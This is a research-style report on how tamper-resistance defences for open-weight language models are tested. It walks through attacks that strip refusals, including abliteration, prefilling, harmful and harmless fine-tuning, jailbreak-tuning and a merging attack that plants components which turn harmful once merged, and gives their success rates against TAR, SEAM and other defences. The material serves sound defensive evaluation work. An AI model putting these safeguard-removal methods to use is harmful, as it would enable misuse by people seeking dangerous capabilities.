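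Any developer who finds a hole like this should patch it, but the new score is harder to interpret. The new 29.7% is for an attack that the defence had already been adjusted to resist in a slightly different form. The earlier 58.7% is a better guide to what a new kind of attack might do, though it is probably too pessimistic because the designers singled this attack out for having worked. After the patch, the attack was no longer held out, so the suite could reveal less about attacks the designers had not thought of.

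Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses by similar means. That is a reasonable plan before the weights are released, but it is too late afterwards, because attackers can keep trying new attacks on copies the developer can no longer fix.

### Attacks that need no training

The case studies by Qi and colleagues used only the kind of attack that the designers had claimed to resist. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav used other kinds of attack to test TAR and a second defence, SEAM. SEAM links the model's harmful and ordinary abilities during training, so that an attacker who fine-tunes the model for harmful abilities damages its ordinary ones.

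TAR and SEAM both work by interfering with an attacker's training, but abliteration and prefilling don't train the model. Abliteration removes an internal signal associated with refusing. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled, as scored by a judge model. BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench are public collections of harmful requests.

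| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusal training | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusal training | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
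| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM had the lowest scores before any attack, but after abliteration it was nearly as compliant on two of the three collections as a model with no added defence. A tester who tried only prefilling would have seen scores of at most 10% and might have passed the model. Combining the two attacks sometimes worked less well than abliteration alone, so a suite with only the combination would also have missed the worst case. The abliteration figures use the attacker's best result from 96 variants of the edit for each request, so they overstate what a single edited copy would do.

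TAR held up better, but its HarmBench row is unreliable. The main comparison gives 33% after abliteration, while the paper's analysis of search effort gives 77% for what it describes as the same full search. The higher figure fits the other evidence better. An appendix repeats it, and the analysis reports that five variants chosen at random succeed on 52% of the requests. The best of all 96 can hardly do worse than the best of five. The lower figure would mean that abliteration hardly affected TAR on these requests.

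The abstract is also too generous about the starting point. It describes success rates rising from below 10%, but TAR fulfilled 29% of the HarmBench requests with no attack at all, close to the 31.4% that TAR's own designers had measured on a different Llama model. (The abstract gives 96% as the top of the range after attack. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, which appears to describe the same experiments, gives 97%.)

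These results are limited as evidence about TAR for two more reasons. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while the original used 64. Longer simulated attacks gave longer protection in the original experiments, so the full training procedure might have done better. TAR's designers had also claimed resistance only to fine-tuning. The new tests do not refute that claim, but they show that it gives little assurance to someone whose adversary will try the easiest method first.

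TAR's lower rates may also be partly due to damage to the model. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 68.0% for the model with ordinary refusal training. Abliteration barely changed either score, so a utility constraint would not have ruled out the attack.

A separate experiment in the same paper compares the two classes of attack directly. With ordinary refusal training, the model fulfilled 76.6% of BeaverTails requests after fine-tuning and 99% after abliteration. TAR reduced these rates to 50.4% and 83%. Kuo and colleagues also built a defence that simulates abliteration during training. It cut the abliteration rate to 65% but gave no protection against fine-tuning, where the rate was 76.8%. Combining it with TAR lowered the rates to 43% after fine-tuning and 67% after abliteration, which are still high. These numbers are comparable only with one another,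 because the experiment used a different judge and different questions from the table above, where TAR's rate on BeaverTails after abliteration is only 26%.

Results also failed to carry over from one model to another. Kuo and colleagues applied TAR to small models from three families, with between one and two billion parameters. Before the attack, all three models fulfilled 5% or less of BeaverTails requests. After abliteration, the Llama model fulfilled 16%, the Qwen model 26% and the Gemma model 76%. Developers who adopt a published defence therefore need to test it on their own model.

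### When a pass says something about new attacks

Passing a test is evidence about untested attacks only if there is reason to expect them to turn out the same way. Random sampling would be one such reason. If testers could draw 26 attacks at random from U and all of them failed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 11% of the attacks in U succeed, since 0.89^26 is about 0.05. But some attacks could still succeed, and an attacker searches for those and needs only one. Real suites are also not random samples. Twenty variations on one dataset, as in TAR's suite, provide much less information than 20 unrelated attacks, and Qi and colleagues point out that a proper average should account for such clusters.

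Understanding why a defence works is a better reason to trust it than a passed attack suite. If dangerous knowledge is truly absent from the weights, any attack that only unlocks what the model already knows must fail, whether it uses fine-tuning, abliteration or a clever prompt. The attacker then has to supply the knowledge, so the defence's strength depends on how much material that takes. Data filtering is the method most likely to give this protection. If the developer used unlearning, a validator should test the claim that the knowledge is gone. Qi and colleagues suggest varying the format of the questions and fine-tuning the model on unrelated data. If the knowledge comes back in either case, the claim is wrong. If it does not, that is stronger evidence for the defence than passing a few more variations of an attack it already resists.

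Refusal-based defences have a harder task because they must block every way of reaching the knowledge. The best available evidence comes from testing them against classes of attack that the designers left out of training and tuning, and against adaptive attacks by people who know how the defence works. Each class of attack that fails makes it somewhat more likely that the next will fail too. A mathematical proof covering every attack within a stated budget would settle the question, but the evidence for TAR is experimental.

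The developer can also narrow the claim, which makes U smaller. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and buyers find that useful even though it doesn't cover longer attacks. Similarly, a claim about 500 steps of full fine-tuning is much easier to check than a claim about "tampering". The testers still have to search thoroughly within the limits, including different seeds and step sizes, and the developer has to state the limits wherever it advertises the defence. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a burglar has to bring unusual tools to the safe, whereas someone who downloads a model can use any method at home.

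### What a higher cost is worth

Developers of these defences can reply that a defence doesn't have to be perfectly robust to be worth having. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get round TAR, and they present it as a supplement to other measures that increases the initial effort an attack requires. TAR appears to do this for some attacks. In one comparison, an attacker needed fewer than 20 steps to overcome an older unlearning method, while TAR withstood the same attack for all 1,000 steps of the test.

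The weakness in this reply is that an attacker pays for the cheapest attack that works. Let c(a) be the cost of attack a, and let A* and U* be the successful attacks in the suite and among all those available. Then

min { c(a) : a ∈ A* } ≥ min { c(a) : a ∈ U* }

The cheapest successful attack that testers find gives only an upper limit on the cost of breaking a defence, because a cheaper attack may exist. Suppose a defence raises the cost of fine-tuning a model for harm from $10 to $10,000, but editing out the model's refusals costs $20. An attacker can then spend $20, so the defence has raised the cost of misuse by only $10. Kuo and colleagues chose abliteration and prefilling partly because attackers are likely to try such cheap methods before fine-tuning.

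It also matters how much more computation a defence forces an attacker to use. Nasr and colleagues distinguish defences that would take more computation to break than anyone has, as in cryptography, from those that a cluster of graphics cards could break in a day. Every defence in this section is much closer to the second kind.

Making safeguards harder to remove helps most when nobody is looking for the easiest way to remove them. Qi and colleagues agree that a defence can be useful even if it only makes innocent fine-tuning less likely to remove a model's safeguards. There is some evidence that TAR does this. Its designers fine-tuned the biosecurity-protected model on economics texts, which raised its economics score by five points and its biosecurity score by only two. However, the harmless biology text that Qi and colleagues used did undo the protection, so an operator cannot assume that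 its own data will have as little effect as the economics texts did. For a developer deciding whether to release weights, the protection is limited by the effort needed for the easiest known attack, which can only fall as more people try.

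## Building the attack suite and searching for the strongest attack

Testers have to find the easiest attack on a defence with a budget that will run out long before the possible attacks do. A sound search has five steps:

1. Try attacks from every class that the developer's claim covers.
2. Search for the settings that make each attack strongest.
3. Keep some attacks hidden from the developer.
4. Add an attack designed by people who know how the defence works.
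5. Stop according to a rule fixed before testing begins.

*TamperBench* (KDD 2026) is the most useful worked example of the first two steps. It tests 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, and its toolkit is open source.

### Covering every class

| Class | What the attacker does | Attacks in TamperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | Trains the model on harmful answers | Three: changing every weight, training a small add-on, and training in French |
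| Harmless fine-tuning | Trains the model on innocent text | Two: changing every weight and training a small add-on |
| Changes to internal activations | Alters or removes signals inside the model, as abliteration does | One, which alters the numbers that represent the prompt |
| Prompts | Uses a jailbreak or writes the start of the answer | None |
| Combinations | Uses several methods at once | Three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model to obey a particular jailbreak |

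Each class of attack can expose a weakness that the others miss. For example, harmless fine-tuning can expose knowledge that a defence has hidden but not removed, and it shows how an ordinary customer might accidentally weaken the safeguards.

Testers should run attacks both separately and together. Kuo and colleagues attacked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model protected by SEAM, the defence that links harmful and ordinary abilities. The model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests after prefilling, 41% after abliteration and 80% after both. On a TAR model of the same size, adding prefilling to abliteration lowered the rate from 22% to 13%.

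Each attack also needs a control run on an undefended copy of the model. If the attack fails there too, something is probably wrong with the attack, and its failure against the defended copy is not evidence that the defence works. A developer that filtered its training data may have no undefended copy, in which case a similar model of the same size is the best substitute.

### Searching the settings

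For eight of the nine attacks, *TamperBench* ran 40 trials on each model. Optimisation software chose the settings for each trial, such as the length of training, using the results of earlier trials. StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful requests with its own scoring method, then gave the attacked model a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. A sample of 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, measured general ability. *TamperBench* discarded any trial that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value and kept the remaining trial with the highest harmfulness score.

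For one model, this comes to 320 training runs. If each run took an hour of GPU time at an assumed $3, the search would cost $960, though a frontier model would need far more hardware.

Forty trials may exceed the attacker's budget in the developer's claim. The illustrative claim about cyber misuse allowed 20 attempts, so an attack that first worked on the 35th would not refute it. Testers should record the trials in order and report the best result after 20 as well as after 40. The best of many noisy scores also tends to overstate an attack's strength, so testers should score the winning attack again on fresh requests.

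The strongest attack found on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. This score is an average, not the percentage of requests the model fulfilled. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the models and averaged 0.84 across all 21. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed every weight and 0.81 when it trained an add-on. A tester who ran only ordinary fine-tuning would therefore have measured nearly the same average harmfulness, but would have missed the strongest attack on at least 14 models.

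The team searched the settings of every attack except the one on internal activations, because each run of that attack took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The attack looked comparatively mild against models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but searching its settings might have made it stronger.

The 10% limit made a large difference for some models. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores about 10%. Attacks that cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10% usually also cut its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding by at least 10%, so MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for those abilities. But MMLU-Pro scores did not track results on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, so testers checking a claim about pathogens should measure biological ability directly.

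### Defences under the same search

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published. The undefended model reached a worst-case harmfulness of 0.88. The version defended with CRL, which changes how the model represents harmful requests internally, reached 0.87.

TAR did better, cutting the worst case by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but TAR still scored only 0.24 with a more lenient grader. The low starting score also weakened the utility constraint, because *TamperBench* applies the 10% limit to each model's own original score. An attack on TAR therefore only had to preserve a score of about 0.16, and a model that weak would probably be of little use to anyone, including an attacker. Testers should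 also compare the attacked model with the undefended one.

TAR looks better on average than in the worst case. Across the malicious attacks, it refused an average of 38% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. An attacker might have to try more settings to break TAR, but the testers did so with a few dozen trials.

The team also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models with their designers' recommended settings. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is worse than guessing, and average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

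The rebuilding may have caused some of these failures. The team found no evidence that RSN-Tune worked even when they ran its designers' code, and ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's training data did as much damage as CTRL.

To give the defences a better chance, the team tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Under that attack, the tuned Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version. A developer who published only the Qwen result under the weakened attack could have claimed near-total success.

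The main tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading open-weight models. In a limited check with 30 trials per attack, the undefended Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was also easy to tamper with. Larger models are therefore not safer by default, but the team tested no defences on them. They also studied only refusal-based defences, so the results provide little evidence about data filtering.

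### Keeping some attacks hidden

Any developer can download *TamperBench* and tune a defence until it passes. A public suite is useful for finding faults during development, but the final test also needs attacks that the developer has not seen. These should be different types of attack from the public ones, but they must fall within what the developer claims the defence can resist, or the developer can fairly object to the test. Each time the developer patches the defence against a hidden attack, the testers need a new one.

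In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) included a prompt attack from the UK's AI Security Institute that only the co-authors affiliated with the institute could see. They mainly asked whether the results of tampering attacks predict the results of prompt attacks that testers have not yet tried. If so, testers may be able to leave out some attacks.

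They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to make it unlearn dangerous biology. They saved each model at eight points in its training and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biosecurity questions that some of these models answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

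| Defence | No attack | Strongest prompt attack | Strongest tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Prompts, for instance, seemed to have almost no effect on representation rerouting, but tampering restored most of the lost score. A single training step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. According to the abstract, 16 steps are enough to undo unlearning, although the appendix lists some runs of up to 50. TAR resisted tampering best, but its model was barely fluent.

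The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the strongest prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's hidden attack on 60. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what new prompts might achieve, but the hidden attack did better on the other five models.

### How far the suite can shrink

Che and colleagues also looked for patterns in how well 11 attacks worked against 65 models. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success, which suggests that the attacks overlap considerably. But each pattern is a mixture of all 11 attacks, so the result does not show that a tester could run only three.

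A more direct test used the results of a few attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would do on each model. With four prompt attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. When the four could include tampering attacks, the correlation rose to 0.83, which still leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained. The best sets of four usually included attacks from several classes.

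These results support dropping some prompt attacks when testing for a weight release. Results from the five kinds were correlated across models, at 0.78 to 0.97, so one or two could replace the rest. The prompt attacks also used a lot of compute. The most demanding search ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times, while Che and colleagues count 1 to 16 training passes for each fine-tuning attack.

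The case for dropping kinds of fine-tuning from the suite is much weaker, because training every weight and training an add-on produced quite different patterns of success. The study's predictions also cover new prompt attacks, whereas the developer of an open-weight model mainly needs to know about new kinds of tampering. Success in recovering WMDP answers was a poor guide to performance on the institute's own biology evaluation, so each harm domain needs separate testing.

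All 65 models came from the same original model, and many were snapshots of the same training run, so they provide less evidence than 65 unrelated models would. Most of the eight methods were also not designed to resist fine-tuning. Against a defence that was, an easier attack could be the strongest, even though fine-tuning usually is. In one experiment by Kuo and colleagues, a SEAM model fulfilled 73.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 98% after abliteration.

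Tampering results are too pessimistic to replace prompt tests for production deployment. Tampering raised representation rerouting's score to 66%, while the strongest prompt attack raised it only to 28%.

### Attacks by people who know the defence

An adaptive attack starts from what the defence assumes about the attacker. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each relied on a limited picture of the attack. They group these pictures into four types:

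- Some defences keep the model safe after any small change to its weights or activations, but a larger change may get past them.
- Others scramble the internal features that represent harmful answers, which further training may rebuild.
- Defences such as TAR and Booster simulate an attack of one or more training steps, and a real attack can last longer.
- SEAM and SDD tie harmful abilities to useful ones, so that training the model for harm should also make it less capable. An attacker can avoid this by not training the model at all.

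The designers of the adaptive attack therefore need to know which type they are facing. The developer should give them the training code, a description of the data and the simulated attacks, and any record of attacks that broke earlier versions. They also need their own share of the budget, because a new attack usually takes several attempts to get working. If a developer refuses to share these details, testers can still work from the weights, but they should state that they designed the attack without the details.

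If a defence relies on damaging the model, testers should also measure general ability throughout the attack. The model may become harmful while it is still useful, and an attacker can stop training at that point.

### Deciding when to stop

Without a stopping rule, a developer paying for the tests could end them while the scores are still low, and testers could continue beyond the agreed budget until an attack worked.

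Stopping an attack too early can lead evaluators to underestimate the harm it can do. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to each of four models and fine-tuned the defended models on harmful examples at three step sizes, for a total of 72 runs. Within each run they varied only the length of the attack, checking the model at 21 points. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the largest step size, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

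Longer training did not defeat every defence. VAA kept harmfulness low throughout on the Zephyr model, and in several other runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. But most of the defences would have looked stronger than they were if testing had ended after the first few checks.

Zloczower and colleagues recall a recommendation from earlier work on adversarial attacks, which is to check that doubling the number of attack steps does not increase success. Testers can apply the same check to the number of trials. For the illustrative claim about cyber misuse, with its limit of 10%, the rule might read:

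- If an attack within the budget exceeds 10%, and does so again when repeated, the claim has failed and testing ends.
- Otherwise, testers double the length of each attack and then the number of trials. They finish with that attack when neither doubling raises the best result by more than two percentage points.
- If the result is still rising when the budget runs out, they stop and report that it was rising.

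A developer that wants to find the cheapest successful attack can pay for testing to continue after one attack succeeds. A level result may apply to only one way of running the attack, as TAR's did, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Attacks that no suite covers

Published tests of these defences omit four common ways of changing a model, or include them only in a mild form. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision to save memory, and distillation trains a second model to imitate the first. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that each can weaken a model's safety, but report that nobody has studied them as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Che and colleagues tested pruning, but removed a fixed 15% of the weights and did not search for the most damaging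 choice.

Merging deserves attention because an attacker can prepare models for it. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that plants components in models that behave safely on their own but become harmful once merged. It reports harmful-response rates of up to 85.4% in experiments with nine models and four merging methods. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that how to preserve adversarial robustness during merging is underexplored. It also notes that the arithmetic used to add safety training to a model can subtract it.

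Distillation trains a second model with its own weights, so a defence that works by obstructing changes to the original weights may not carry over to it. Whether such defences carry over in practice is an open question.

A validator can cover part of this gap without further training by making several pruned and several quantised versions of the model and putting the same harmful requests to each. These tests would catch accidental failures and the crudest attacks. Until someone develops stronger attacks that use merging, pruning, quantisation and distillation, a validation report should list all four as untested or only lightly tested, and the developer should not claim that the model resists tampering in general.

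### Testing with little computation

Casper and colleagues note that researchers do not yet understand which attacks are essential and which are redundant, so any short list is a matter of judgement. For a refusal-based defence, the evidence favours this order:

1. Score the defended model without any attack, with external guardrails switched off, for both harmfulness and general ability.
2. Try abliteration and prefilling, separately and together. Kuo and colleagues found that ten versions of abliteration, chosen on a separate set of requests, achieved on average 85% of the success of a full search.
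3. Run short harmful fine-tuning attacks, including one that changes every weight and one that trains an add-on.
4. Spend what remains on longer runs, more settings and jailbreak-tuning, starting with whichever attack came closest to succeeding.

For a knowledge-limiting defence, fine-tuning on harmless text should come straight after the first step. Abliteration removes refusals, so it would reveal little about a model that does not refuse but lacks knowledge of the subject. Long prompt searches can wait in both cases if the decision is whether to publish the weights.

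Testing a smaller model from the same family saves money but can hide the larger model's vulnerability. After abliteration, SEAM-protected Llama models fulfilled 38% of harmful requests at 1 billion parameters, 41% at 3 billion and 73% at 8 billion. Small models can also seem less harmful because they write worse answers. In *TamperBench*, the smallest Qwen base model scored lower on harmfulness than the 8-billion-parameter one after malicious attacks, although they refused about equally often.

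An evaluator with little money should run a few attacks on the actual model. If none succeeds, the evaluator can report which attacks the model withstood but should leave the claim unconfirmed until someone can pay for the full search.

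## Testing what the model can do once its safeguards are removed

Testing cannot prove that a defence will hold against every attacker, so a validator should also assume that it fails and measure what the model can then do. Let p be the probability that someone strips the safeguards from a published model, and D the harm the stripped copy would enable beyond what people can already do with existing models. The expected harm from stripped copies is roughly p × D. A refusal-based defence can only lower p, and a single attacker who republishes a stripped copy brings p to 1. The developer can therefore publish the weights even with a weak defence if D is close to zero, but needs an almost unbreakable defence if D is large.

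*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls a worst-case capability test under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. It also says developers should consider the whole range of modified versions that other people might make, as well as the model they trained.

Testers first remove the model's refusals to find out what it can already do. They then train and equip it to be as dangerous as the attacker's budget allows.

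### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published free software for the first stage. They work at the research organisation FAR.AI, and they define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. Measuring this directly would take a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be risky to publish. The toolkit uses a substitute:

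effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions that the model answers correctly. These questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model fulfils. There are 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Suppose a model answers 80% of the WMDP questions correctly. If it complies with 5% of the dangerous requests before its safeguards are removed and 90% afterwards, its score rises from 0.04 to 0.72, and the safety gap is 0.68.

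Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap between original and stripped Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons, while versions stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95%. Stripping hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, so the refusals had not removed the knowledge. Larger models were more accurate but also refused reliably, which kept most of the original scores below 0.05 at every size. The stripped scores rose with size, so the gap widened. Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern.

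These findings cover only two model families with ordinary refusal training, and may not apply to models built to resist tampering.

The absolute scores are also too high, especially for small models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the smallest Llama model's 55% may reflect little real knowledge. Multiplying the two measures assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could overestimate the danger if this assumption is wrong.

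A small gap between a model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed does not mean that the model is safe. According to The Next Web, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Its gap on those tasks would be close to zero because it had no working refusals to remove. The gap shows only how much the refusals were holding back, so the release decision should depend on the model's score with its safeguards removed.

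Outsiders can also compare a model with and without its safeguards after release, once stripped copies are circulating. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point benchmarked 27 models, including two such copies and their standard versions. It asked each question once, with no follow-up, and describes all its figures as lower bounds.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI ran both stages on a near-final version. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had strong machine-learning skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, and who could collect specialist data but could not train such a model from scratch.

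The researchers used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of general ability. The researchers then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third area that OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from dangerous there.

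For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist material, some of it written by o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model. They compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
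| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Better, as was gpt-oss before fine-tuning |
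| Four outside tests by SecureBio, combined | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |

A model tested with its safeguards intact can score well below what it is capable of without them. On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. The model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

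In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. The testers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on the held-back puzzles rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or giving up too early on a promising approach.

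Wallace and colleagues considered the added risk small, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The testers compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models but did not fine-tune those other models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from them. gpt-oss probably added less than it appears to in the table.

The results are also specific to when the tests were run. A 2025 model's weak hacking scores, for example, are no reason to expect weak scores from its successors.

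### The outside review and what the test left open

OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and results. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. Under its agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

METR made 17 recommendations. The gpt-oss model card lists nine as adopted, while METR's own table lists eight, perhaps because METR considers one only partly addressed. The review improved the test. For example, METR asked for extra checks on the protocol test, and OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated the scores and retested every model. METR cared about that test because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not exceeded the expert level.

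OpenAI partly addressed METR's recommendation to have clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached the "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the comparison with other models but not the finding that gpt-oss fell below "High".

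The study also left out better-resourced attackers. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for honest reasons and then publishes its version for others to build on. Wallace and colleagues also did not try putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, which they acknowledge might have added more than their fine-tuning did. Most of their tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. The paper leaves the final judgement of the release's risk to a broader process that also considers threat models and safeguards.

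At least one later release followed a similar test. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines reports releasing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after internal evaluations, testing by four independent organisations and a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether features such as easy customisation would make an existing capability easier to misuse, which test scores alone cannot show.

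### Keeping the knowledge out

A knowledge-limiting defence such as data filtering is meant to lower D itself. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, is the most detailed public test of this idea.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two steps. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, then used a word search to keep every training document with fewer than two of these terms. This kept more than 90% of the collection. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled as relevant or harmless, could then identify which of the remaining documents to remove.

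They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (short fragments of text). They trained one on unfiltered data. For the strictest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, which was about 8% of the main collection and 9% of the higher-quality text used at the end of training. A weaker filter used the classifier for that final text and removed about 5% of it.

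The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. They scored no better than chance on biothreat questions without answer choices. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, even after the researchers removed those that other models could answer without seeing the question.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. These results support the claim that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

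The attack was still small. It used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took around 17 hours on two graphics cards, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per card-hour. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many, and that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But documents filtered out of public web text are still public, so the protection filtering gives depends on how hard they are to find and organise, which nobody has measured well.

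### What filtering costs

Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering process took a day and a half on 80 graphics cards and would cost about $8,600 at the same assumed price. A company that can pay to train a model can easily afford the filtering.

The side effects are harder to estimate. A strict filter also removes harmless documents, and standard tests may miss the abilities the model loses as a result. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) discusses the underlying problem that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. Removing only the unwanted tokens could keep the rest of each document.

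Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. Web text in many languages makes such faults more likely. A developer that has already trained its model cannot use this defence without retraining it.

### When the user supplies the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers to test how well their filtered models could use dangerous information in the prompt. In the "closed-book" version, the model had to answer from memory. In the "open-book" version, the prompt also included the relevant summary, and the filtered models did well.

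Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using dangerous material in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall results. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the summary.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, since anyone who can connect it to a search engine can use the search engine directly. Their argument is persuasive when one paper states the fact plainly. It is less persuasive when someone lacks the training to understand the paper or needs to combine several, because explaining and combining sources is much of what people use language models for.

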